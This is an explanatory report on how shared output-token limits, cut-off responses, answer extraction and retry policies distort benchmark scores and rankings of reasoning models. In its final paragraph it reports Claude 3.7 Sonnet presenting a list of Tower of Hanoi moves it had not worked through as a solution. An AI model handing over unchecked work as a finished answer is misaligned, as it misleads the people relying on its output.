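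The method requires an extra request per item, and the new answer can differ from one that the model has already stated. If a different model writes the new answer, the score can also reflect that model's ability. The Llama-based DeepSeek model scored 68.8% on MMLU when it regenerated its own answers, but 72.5% when Qwen3-8B generated them from the same reasoning. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both the reasoning and the regenerated answer.

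Evaluators who keep an extraction rule can check it against a hand-labelled sample. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends including intermediate numbers, several boxed results, units and malformed answers in the sample. It also recommends a scorer that treats equivalent forms such as 18 and 18.0 as equal, although its own experiment did not test such a scorer.

### Answers found in unfinished reasoning

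An extractor may pick up a passing guess from unfinished reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a model tends to discuss the options one by one, so the last letter before the cut-off may be an option it was about to reject. In mathematics, the last number may be an intermediate result, like the 408 in the pencil question, or an answer the model would have corrected a few lines later.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a run of Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every response reached the limit and the average answer length was zero, yet the reported accuracy was 8.4%. Since there were no final answers to score, the marks must have come from the reasoning.

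Jo and colleagues found that 2.8% to 6.8% of each model's MMLU responses had no closing tag, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. The table shows the results of applying each model's best extraction rule to these responses.

| Model | Rule | Correct | Incorrect | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Wider phrases | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Wider phrases | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
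| Qwen3-8B | Last letter | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | Bracketed letter | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Wider phrases | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

The rules that look only for a letter almost always found one, but it was wrong more often than right. For the Llama-based model, about 29% of the letters found were correct, little better than guessing among four options. The wider-phrase rule found an answer much less often, but those answers were correct 54% to 60% of the time. The models differed as well as the rules, so the rules alone may not explain the gap. Still, a sentence like "C is the correct answer" is better evidence of the model's conclusion than a stray capital letter.

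Giving credit for answers taken from unfinished reasoning can decide a close comparison. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B both scored 82.1% on MMLU with their best rules. These answers account for about 1.0 point of Qwen3-32B's score and 2.6 points of Qwen3-8B's. Without them, the scores would be roughly 81.1% and 79.5%.

Crediting such answers is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what a user could recover from a fixed number of tokens, and if the user could see the reasoning. The scoring rule should then accept only an explicit conclusion, and the evaluator should report how many marks came from unfinished responses. Open-ended numerical questions are safer than multiple-choice questions because a random match is less likely, although an intermediate result can still happen to equal the answer.

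Grading the reasoning as part of the answer is much harder to defend in a comparison with closed models. An open-weight model served without a parser to separate the two would get credit for unfinished work, while a closed model could not get credit for the same work if its provider withholds the reasoning.

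## Responses cut off during reasoning

Under a shared output limit, the answer gets only the tokens left over from the reasoning, and in the second run of the pencil question there were none. Claude also has a shared limit. Anthropic's developer page *Adaptive thinking* describes "max_tokens" as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined. Some older Claude models also accept a thinking budget, which normally has to be smaller than "max_tokens". Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target, not a strict cap, so it leaves room for an answer but doesn't guarantee one.

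Hidden reasoning still counts against the output limit. On OpenRouter, this includes reasoning that the "exclude" option leaves out of the response. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, now calls its limit "max_completion_tokens" instead of "max_tokens". According to a forum reply in *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, the name changed because the setting now caps all the output a customer pays for, including hidden reasoning, rather than the length of the visible text.

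Higher reasoning effort makes an empty answer more likely under the same token limit. In *Responses API*, the forum post about reasoning items with no message, the developer also varied the effort setting of gpt-5.2-codex. With a limit of 400 tokens, zero of five responses were missing the message at low effort, two of five at medium and all five at high. For a very short prompt at high effort, all five responses were empty even with a limit of 800 tokens. Five requests per setting are too few to estimate a rate, but an evaluation that compares effort settings under one low limit would partly measure how often responses at each setting run out of tokens.

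### How each interface reports a cut-off

| Interface | Sign of a cut-off | What a reasoning-only response contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Status "incomplete", with the reason "max_output_tokens" | Reasoning items and no message |
| Chat Completions format, which other providers also offer | Finish reason "length" | A message with an empty or missing content field |
| Anthropic | Stop reason "max_tokens" | Thinking blocks and no text block |
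| Google, generateContent | Finish reason "MAX_TOKENS" | An empty text field |

Two posts on Google's developer forum describe such responses. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a user set a limit of 100 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model used 99 tokens for thinking, and the response had an empty text field and the finish reason "MAX_TOKENS". In *API responsed with no "content" key*, a user named Ganwumeng called Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the Chat Completions format with a limit of 2,000. The finish reason was "length", and the message had no content field. Ganwumeng said this happened in nearly 60% of requests, all with the same prompt.

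In Ganwumeng's response, the completion count is zero, yet the total exceeds the prompt by 1,997 tokens, which are presumably the reasoning. Both posts show usage slightly below the limit (99 of 100 and 1,997 of 2,000), so a harness that detects cut-offs by token count should not require an exact match.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "max_tokens", which marks a cut-off response, among the stop reasons of successful responses, while failed requests return an HTTP error code. A harness that retries only after errors will therefore accept the empty answer. A harness that streams the response also has to wait for the stop reason, which is null in the opening event and arrives in a later one.

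Providers report a full context window differently. Anthropic has a separate stop reason, "model_context_window_exceeded", which Claude 4.5 and later models can return without any special setting. OpenAI gives the reason as "max_output_tokens" whether the response reached the output limit or the context window filled up. An evaluator who sees that reason on a response well below the requested limit should suspect that the prompt and response together filled the window, in which case a higher output limit would not help.

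The stop reason also doesn't show whether the model had begun its answer. If the status is "incomplete" because of the token limit, OpenAI's sample code checks for visible text. It prints any text it finds as partial output, and otherwise reports that the model ran out of tokens during reasoning. A harness that saves both the stop reason and the answer text can make the same distinction after the run.

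### Reports of missing or misleading signals

Users have also described responses in forum posts that do not fit the table. Nobody has publicly reproduced most of the cases below, so they show what a harness may have to handle but not how often such responses occur.

In *Gemini 2.5 API bug* (2025), JensRoland reported that Gemini 2.5 returned no finish reason when it reached the token limit while thinking. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash returned "MAX_TOKENS" as expected. A later reply said the problem appeared to be fixed, but logs from before the fix could still contain cut-off responses with no finish reason.

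Some empty Gemini responses came back marked as finished. In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, Haojia_Gu described intermittent responses with the finish reason "STOP", no text and about 1,500 output tokens, all counted as reasoning. Another user in the thread had the same problem when extracting text from images. The replies suggested loosening the safety filters, but the thread does not establish a cause. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a user had set the limit to 65,536 tokens, and the model stopped with "STOP" and no text after using fewer than 5,000. The output limit cannot explain that case, so raising it would not help. An evaluator who counted only "MAX_TOKENS" responses would miss the empty answer.

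Claude can also return an empty response with the stop reason "end_turn", which normally means that the model finished its response. Anthropic says this typically happens after a tool result and that these responses are only two or three tokens long. Evaluators can therefore use the token count to distinguish them from responses that used thousands of tokens on reasoning.

A participant in the *Responses API* thread complained that when the limit cuts off the visible answer to a non-streaming request, Chat Completions does not return the part already written. Nobody else in the thread confirmed this. If it is true, an empty content field from Chat Completions does not prove that the model was still reasoning.

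People can also misdiagnose an empty answer when they don't have the finish reason. In *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user asked Qwen3.5-4B where baseball's 2020 World Series was played, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The answer field was empty. In the reasoning field, the model repeatedly proposed and rejected the same few stadiums until the text broke off after the word "Wait". An automated reply blamed the reasoning parser and ruled out the token limit. The broken-off text suggests the limit was the cause, but the user had printed only the message, which doesn't include the finish reason. The reply suggested removing the parser, which would have moved the reasoning into the answer field, where an extractor could have picked a stadium from it.

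### How far a short limit lowers the score

*Inference for Reasoning Models* measured the effect of the limit alone. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K questions at seven limits, with the same prompts, temperature and extraction rule each time. Thinking was apparently off, so the responses were ordinary worked solutions.

| Output limit (tokens) | Correct | Cut-off rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
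| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A score of 0.08% is one correct answer out of 1,319 questions. Almost all the improvement came as the limit rose from 128 to 512 tokens, the range in which most solutions ended. The last doubling of the limit added only 1.14 points, because few responses still reached it.

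The score at 256 tokens is harder to interpret. Only 40.8% of responses finished, so even if all of them were correct, at least 10.75 points of the 51.55% score came from responses that reached the limit. Some of those may have stated the answer before they were cut off, and in others the extractor may have picked out a number that happened to match. The score at this limit therefore depends on the length of the model's solutions and chance matches by the extractor, as well as the model's ability.

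With thinking on, the 256-token limit left no room for any answers, hence the 8.4% score that came entirely from unfinished reasoning.

### Separating finished and cut-off responses

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula in *The Coupling Tax* for how much of a score depends on responses that finished. They also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking on and off under the same total token limits. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. At 512 tokens, it scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on.

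The 87.5% is far above the 51.55% that *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports at the same limit. Responses averaged 146 tokens in the first study and about 290 in a related run from the second, probably because the prompts differed. A limit adequate for one prompt can cut off most responses to another, even with the same model and questions.

The formula needs four quantities:

- $L$ is the length a response would reach if there were no limit.
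- $F$ is the share of questions for which $L$ is no more than the limit $b$, so the response finishes.
- $a_c$ is the accuracy on responses that finish (c for complete).
- $a_t$ is the accuracy on responses that the limit cuts off (t for truncated).

Out of $N$ questions, $N F$ get a finished response, and $N F a_c$ of those are correct. The other $N(1-F)$ responses reach the limit, and the scorer marks $N(1-F)a_t$ of them correct. Adding the correct responses and dividing by $N$ gives

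$$\text{accuracy} = F \times a_c + (1-F) \times a_t.$$

With thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished and 99.0% of those were correct. The scorer marked 31.8% of the rest correct. The formula gives

$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 37.0\% + 19.9\% = 56.9\%.$$

This necessarily matches the observed score because the formula is an accounting identity, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. It would hold for any division of the responses into two groups. Splitting the score this way shows that about 20 of the 57 points came from responses that had not finished.

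Those 20 points depend heavily on the extractor, which looked for boxed text, then for GSM8K's answer marker of four hash signs, then for the words "Final answer:", and otherwise took the last number in the output. Nie and colleagues say accuracy falls below 6% without such help, which they take as a sign that cut-off responses rarely contain an answer. But the stricter rule must also have rejected most finished responses. Only 6.1% of all responses had an explicit final-answer marker, and 93.8% of those were correct, so counting only marked answers gives an accuracy of 5.7%. Giving no credit for cut-off responses, but scoring finished ones as before, would have given 37.0%.

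The split between finished and cut-off responses is also approximate, because the study counted a response as finished if it used less than 95% of the limit. Counting every response that stopped before the limit would raise the finished share from 37.4% to 41.3%. If all of those additional responses were correct, the accuracy of the remaining cut-off responses would be about 27% instead of 31.8%. The study could have avoided this estimate by recording why each response stopped.

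### Why finished responses look so accurate

Under a tight limit, the responses that finish are disproportionately those to easy questions. The 99.0% therefore describes Qwen3-8B's accuracy on roughly the easiest third of the test, not the accuracy it would reach if every response finished.

Accuracy among finished responses falls as responses to harder questions begin to finish. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, only one response finished within a 1,024-token limit, and it was correct. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% finished, and 78.7% of those were correct. At the same limit with thinking on, the model scored 81.4% on the benchmark's easiest level and 21.6% on its hardest. This gap reflects both harder mathematics and more frequent cut-offs.

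An evaluator therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that the cut-off responses would have done as well as the finished ones. Assuming that they would all have failed is too harsh, since many were heading toward a correct answer. How to score them is a separate decision, but the formula can be used to calculate how much that decision affects the result. In the 512-token run, it applied to 62.6% of the questions.

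The formula is also less reliable as a forecast, because both accuracies change with the limit. Nie and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 GSM8K questions and used them to predict scores across the tested limits, with an average error of about 3.5 points. On five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language-model tests, values measured at 512 tokens predicted the score at 2,048 tokens to within 0.8 points. On MATH-500, values measured at 1,024 tokens predicted a score at 2,048 tokens that was about 12 points too low. Between those two limits, the accuracy of cut-off responses rose from 17.8% to 36.5%, probably because more of them had reached a result before the limit.

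### The limit at which thinking starts to pay

Thinking is worth its tokens only if enough responses finish to beat the same model with thinking off. Call the accuracy with thinking off $a_{\text{off}}$. Setting the two scores equal and solving for $F$ gives the share of responses that must finish:

$$F = \frac{a_{\text{off}} - a_t}{a_c - a_t}.$$

With the 512-token values from GSM8K, the share of responses that must finish for thinking on to match the accuracy of thinking off is $(93.1 - 31.8)/(99.0 - 31.8)$, or about 91%. Only 37.4% finished at that limit, so accuracy was much lower with thinking on. At 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished and accuracy with thinking on reached 93.1%, level with thinking off, but thinking used an average of 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 without it.

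Thinking can help more on harder tests, but it needs a higher limit. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks and on MATH-500.

| Test | Output limit (tokens) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 256 | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |
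| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |

Thinking begins to score higher than not thinking at a limit between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks combined, and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. This point varies considerably between individual tasks. Thinking was 16 points ahead at 1,024 tokens on questions about dates, but 3.7 points behind at 2,048 on judgements about causes. Using a single limit for a mixed set of tasks could therefore make thinking appear to help with one skill and harm another, when the tasks differ mainly in how much reasoning they need.

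The crossover also differs between models, which can reverse a ranking. With thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% and finished only 0.7% of its responses. With thinking off, the larger model led by 95.5% to 93.1%.

Nie and colleagues' data suggest that the loss from thinking under a tight limit depends more on model generation than on model size, although they conclude that it grows with size. The 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 family, while the 9B and 27B models belong to the newer Qwen3.5. At 512 tokens, thinking lowered the 9B model's score by 77.7 points and the 27B model's by 77.1. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 36.2 points and, in a smaller test of 120 questions, Qwen3-32B's by 38.3. The newer models reasoned for longer, with a median response of 993 tokens for the 9B model compared with 540 for Qwen3-8B.

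In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also gained from higher token limits. Its MATH-500 score rose from 28.4% at 1,024 tokens to 49.0% at 4,096, although 22% of its responses still had no final answer at the higher limit. The model has no non-thinking mode, so the study could not include a test for a crossover. As a remedy, Nie and colleagues propose giving the answer its own token budget.

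### Cut-off rates under large limits

Much higher limits remove most cut-offs on easier tests but leave many on the hardest. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied whether models repeat the same wrong answers and recorded how often responses reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. Every model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The table covers the four reasoning models and, for comparison, the two Qwen models with thinking off. AMC is another American mathematics competition, and the GPQA column covers GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset.

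| Cut-off rate | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.6% | 2.3% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.6% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.3% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.3% | 1.8% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

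All four reasoning models had under 1% of their responses cut off on MATH-500, but between 7.9% and 11.4% on AIME. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 6.8%, but its table lists that figure for Qwen3-8B with thinking off.) An average over the whole study would hide this difference. Qwen3-8B with thinking on reached the limit in about 1.2% of its responses overall, because only 720 of its 9,368 responses were to AIME problems.

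The AIME cut-offs are frequent enough to matter in a close comparison. Olmo-3-Think-32B scored 77.5% with 10.3% of its responses cut off, and Qwen3-32B scored 76.3% with 7.9% cut off. A higher limit might widen the 1.2-point gap or reverse it. This caution does not apply to their MATH-500 scores, because at most 0.4% of either model's responses were cut off.

At this limit, Qwen3-8B scored 95.7% on MATH-500 with thinking on and 84.5% with it off. At 2,048 tokens, Nie and colleagues had found scores almost 14 points lower on the same test with thinking on than with it off. The studies used different temperatures and software, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

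Long reasoning does not explain every cut-off. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B reached the limit more often with thinking off (2.3%) than with thinking on (0.2%), even though its responses averaged only 1,922 tokens with thinking off. The limit is 17 times that average, so a response that reached it was probably stuck in a loop. On AIME with thinking on, the average response was about 16,000 tokens, half the limit, so some of the cut-off responses were probably still making progress.

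Althoubi tested open-weight models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the largest closed models of 2026. Posts on Google's forum show that closed models can also run out of tokens under large limits. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a Gemini 2.5 Pro response with 65,535 thinking tokens and no answer. In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, a Gemini 3 Pro user suspected that very long thinking had exhausted the 65,536-token maximum. The user had accidentally set the temperature to zero and later saw Google's warning that this can degrade reasoning. The explanation is untested, but it could affect evaluators, who often set the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable. Neither post gives a rate, so anyone testing a closed model has to count the cut-offs in their own runs, separately for each benchmark.

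## Scoring a response that has no answer

When the output limit cuts off a response before the answer, the evaluator can mark the item wrong, leave it out of the average, ask the model again or discard the whole run. This choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 questions under the same limit. Model A finishes 90 responses and gets 72 right. Model B finishes 70 and gets 63 right.

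| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished responses | 90 | 70 |
| Correct answers | 72 | 63 |
| Score with missing answers marked wrong | 72% | 63% |
| Score with missing answers excluded | 80% | 90% |
| Lowest and highest possible scores | 72% to 82% | 63% to 93% |

A leads by 9 points under the first rule and B leads by 10 under the second. A finishes more often, and B is more often right when it finishes.

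The lowest possible score assumes that every missing answer would have been wrong, and the highest assumes that every one would have been right. The distance between them equals the share of missing answers. A's whole range lies inside B's, so these results cannot show which model would have scored higher if every response had finished. A could have won by as much as 19 points or lost by as much as 21. If both models would have answered the same share $r$ of their missing questions correctly, they would tie when

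$$72 + 10r = 63 + 30r,$$

which gives $r = 0.45$. B wins if the share is higher and A wins if it is lower. The evaluator can find out only by running the missing questions again with more room.

The bounds are much tighter when few answers are missing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how models reason about preferences, reports them for 8,640 responses, 185 of which had no complete answer. Accuracy was 83.46% with the missing answers marked wrong, 85.29% with them excluded and 85.60% with them assumed right.

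The same study also put the tasks in groups of six and counted a group as correct only if all six answers were right. The 185 missing responses affected 144 of the 1,440 groups. Excluding those groups gave a score of 38.73%, which is higher than the 36.53% the model would have scored if every missing answer had been right. This happened because 120 of the 144 groups already contained a wrong answer, so excluding them removed groups that would have failed whatever the missing answers were. An evaluator who scores items in groups should therefore calculate the bounds for the group score.

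### What each policy estimates

The last column of the table treats each score as an estimate of the model's accuracy if no response had been cut off.

| Policy | What the score estimates | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Mark wrong | Chance of a right answer within the limit, on one attempt | Too low |
| Exclude | Accuracy on the questions the model finished | Usually too high |
| Retry with the same limit | Chance of a right answer within the limit, with extra attempts after a cut-off | Uncertain, but never below the first-attempt score |
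| Retry with a higher limit | Roughly, accuracy under the higher limit | Small if few responses still reach the limit |
| Fail the run | Nothing until a run passes | Depends on which runs pass |

Marking missing answers wrong is simple and keeps every question in the average, but answers can be missing for very different reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, scored an item zero if an API error or a content filter left no response. It reported how common these cases were, so readers can see their effect and not mistake a server fault for a gap in the model's knowledge of statistics.

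*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts a completed response with no readable option as wrong on ordinary multiple-choice questions. On questions where none of the options is right, it calculates its rates only from completed, readable responses and counts the others separately. This is sensible, because a model should decline to choose on such a question, and a scorer could mistake an empty response for a decision not to choose. Harm tests have a similar problem, since an empty response can pass for a refusal.

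Excluding missing answers raises a score even when the missing questions are no harder than the rest. *IsoSci* (2026), a set of science problems, recalculated Qwen3-32B's accuracy using only the 194 of 288 items that had valid responses both with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose from 37% to 54%. Dropping 94 items that had scored zero would produce the whole rise, however hard they were, because 37% of 288 is about 107 right answers, and 107 out of 194 is 55%. The rise therefore doesn't confirm the paper's claim that invalid responses were concentrated on harder items. Of the 94 dropped items, 80 had invalid responses in both modes, which is better evidence that the questions affected whether responses were valid.

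Some evaluators compare two models only on questions that both finished. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes this comparison among its checks. The comparison avoids the unfairness of scoring the models on different questions, but the shared questions still tend to be the easier ones. It also requires results for each question, not just totals. If model A finished all 70 questions that model B finished, the totals might be consistent with A getting anywhere from 52 to 70 of them right, compared with B's 63.

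Before comparing thinking on with thinking off, Althoubi checks that both produce readable answers at similar rates, since the comparison is meaningful only if they do. Althoubi took this rule from another researcher, Bahuguna, who had enforced it against a preregistered result. The cut-off rate can't replace the answer rate. On AMC, about 15 of Qwen3-8B's 664 responses with thinking on were cut off, but only about 10 had no answer, so the extractor must have found answers in some of the cut-off responses.

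### Rankings under seven limits

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, shows how both the output limit and the counting rule affect a ranking. The study tested LLaMA-3 8B, LLaMA-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 2,017 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question at temperature zero under seven output limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, giving 56,476 responses in total.

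The table shows the leading model at four of the limits, with cut-off responses marked wrong. An asterisk means the lead over the second-place model was not statistically significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right.

| Output limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1%* |
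| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2%* | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8%* | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0%* |

The leading model changes with the token limit on all three benchmarks. The clearest reversal is on GSM8K, where LLaMA-3.3 70B leads by almost 14 points at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS 20B leads clearly from 1,024 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model leads at 512 tokens and the 70B model at 1,024. The final changes of leader on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond could be due to chance.

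Guedes de Souza and Panisson also scored each model on only the questions it finished, which they warn inflates its accuracy, and on the questions that all four models finished. At 4,096 tokens, the standard scores and the scores on the shared questions were:

| Benchmark | All questions | Questions all four models finished |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS 20B 94.9%, Qwen-3 32B 91.7% | GPT-OSS 20B 95.9%, Qwen-3 32B 93.2% |
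| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS 20B 51.0%, LLaMA-3.3 70B 50.0% | GPT-OSS 20B 85.9%, Qwen-3 32B 64.8% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B 70.8%, LLaMA-3.3 70B 67.1% | Qwen-3 32B first with 86.7% |

The counting rule matters little on GSM8K, where all four models finished the same 1,264 of the 1,319 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all four finished only 71 of the 198 questions, largely because Qwen-3 32B was often cut off. GPT-OSS 20B scores about 35 points higher on those 71 questions than on the full set, so they don't represent the full benchmark well.

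On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B ranks first when all questions count, but Qwen-3 32B ranks first on the questions that every model finished. The paper attributes GPT-OSS 20B's overall lead to finishing more often rather than reasoning better. That explains why the order changes, but it does not establish that Qwen-3 32B would win on all 500 questions with a higher limit, because its advantage might not extend to the questions that at least one model did not finish.

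The study left out dedicated reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because an output limit might restrict the visible answer but not the hidden reasoning. However, two of the four models it tested, Qwen-3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, also reason before they answer. Most current interfaces apply one limit to both the reasoning and the answer, so the same experiment would now be possible on many more models.

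### Retries and extra attempts

A retry generates a new response, which may differ from the first even at temperature zero. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found 1,193 cases in which a model finished with a right answer under one limit and a wrong answer under a higher one. They call this overthinking, but variation between repeated requests is a more likely explanation. The models had no information about the limit, so at temperature zero a response that finished under the lower limit should have been the same under the higher one. LLaMA-3 8B, the only model the study ran through three hosts, accounts for 712 of the cases, although LLaMA-3.3 70B, with a single host, accounts for another 297.

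This variation makes retries less neutral than they seem. Take a question that a model answers correctly on 50% of attempts and incorrectly on 20%, with the remaining 30% cut off. One attempt gives an expected score of 50%. If the evaluator repeats the question once after a cut-off, the expected score is

$$0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 65\%.$$

If the evaluator repeats each cut-off question until a response finishes, the score approaches $0.50/0.70$, or 71%. The score rises without any improvement in the model, because the evaluator retries cut-off responses but not finished wrong answers. Giving every question two attempts and averaging the results would leave the expected score at 50%.

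The bias favours models that run out of tokens most often. In the 100-question comparison, retrying every missing answer once would give model B 30 extra attempts and model A 10.

Retries reduce uncertainty about missing answers. Before its last round of retries, *Ask, Relax, or Act?* was apparently missing 700 of its 8,640 responses. The study retried 577 of them; 515 finished and 62 reached the limit again. This narrowed the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores from about 8 points to about 2. But the resulting 83.46% is not a first-attempt score, because the responses that had already finished did not get a second try.

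The medical benchmark calculates both scores. Its usual method takes the first valid response to each question. As a check, it also scores all 1,273 questions on the first attempt only, counting a failed first attempt as wrong even if the retry succeeded. The difference between the two scores is the gain from retrying.

Rerunning cut-off items with a higher limit introduces less bias than retrying them at the old limit. If the model reproduced its text exactly, rerunning only those items would give the same result as rerunning everything, because the finished responses would not change. With random sampling, the new response may be shorter than the one it replaces, so the final set contains too many short responses. Rerunning every item at the higher limit avoids this bias. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can instead continue the unfinished text from where it stopped.

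Some retries change more than the limit. *Same question, different history* (2026), which examined how models credit historical achievements in different languages, got complete answers from GLM-5.1 in only about 23% of cases and from MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. The researchers turned reasoning off for both models, raised the limit for MiniMax and generated the answers again. Completion rose to about 95% for GLM-5.1 and about 99% for MiniMax. GLM-5.1 had given so few usable answers that some change was necessary, and the released configuration records what they did, but the new results are for the two models without reasoning. Where there were several attempts, the analysis also used the "cleanest available answer", so items with more attempts had more chances of getting a good one.

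### When one missing answer stops the run

Software, rather than the evaluator, often determines how a response with no answer is scored. The May 2026 fix to lmms-eval by dankit replaces a missing response with an empty string instead of letting it crash the run, so the evaluator can inspect the outputs and token counts. The fix didn't change the scoring rules, so a scorer that compares text with the correct answer will mark the empty string wrong.

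The old behaviour made large runs likely to fail. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being missing, a run of 100 items has about a 37% chance of finishing, and a run of 1,000 items has almost none. An evaluator who repeated the run until it succeeded would have ended up with an unusual run in which every response was short enough to finish.

The new behaviour loses less data but adds no warning. In the proposal, dankit acknowledged that the change might make missing responses harder to notice and offered to add logging if the maintainers wanted it. An evaluator who looks only at the final score could now miss a fault that would previously have stopped the run.

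Other harnesses can end up with a mixed policy by accident. A harness that retries only failed requests will try again after a server error but mark a cut-off response wrong.

Rejecting a run can still be useful if the evaluator sets the threshold in advance and applies it to every model. *Same question, different history* recommends a short completion check for each model before a large run, which would reveal a 23% completion rate early. Rejecting models after the full run is riskier, because the published table may leave out the models that reason longest.

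### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument about whether reasoning models had failed a set of puzzles or had been unable to write out the solutions. The paper tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made larger. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

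Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though they were mostly well below the limit. The paper concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives these lengths for the final list alone:

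| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model could not write out the solution for 13 disks even if it did no reasoning first. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, for which the scorer had given models zero, had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and a boat that holds three cannot carry six or more pairs across.

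Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials for a firm result. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Lawsen later described it as a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Marcus cited this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* to dismiss the reply. Its being a joke does not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check, or the fact that the larger River Crossing puzzles are impossible. The reply also conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well below the size at which the answer stops fitting.

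Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, offered an explanation for some of those earlier failures. Chan repeated the Hanoi test and found that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then an incorrect list of moves it had not worked through. Such a response finishes normally, so neither the stop reason nor the cut-off rate would show that length had affected the result.

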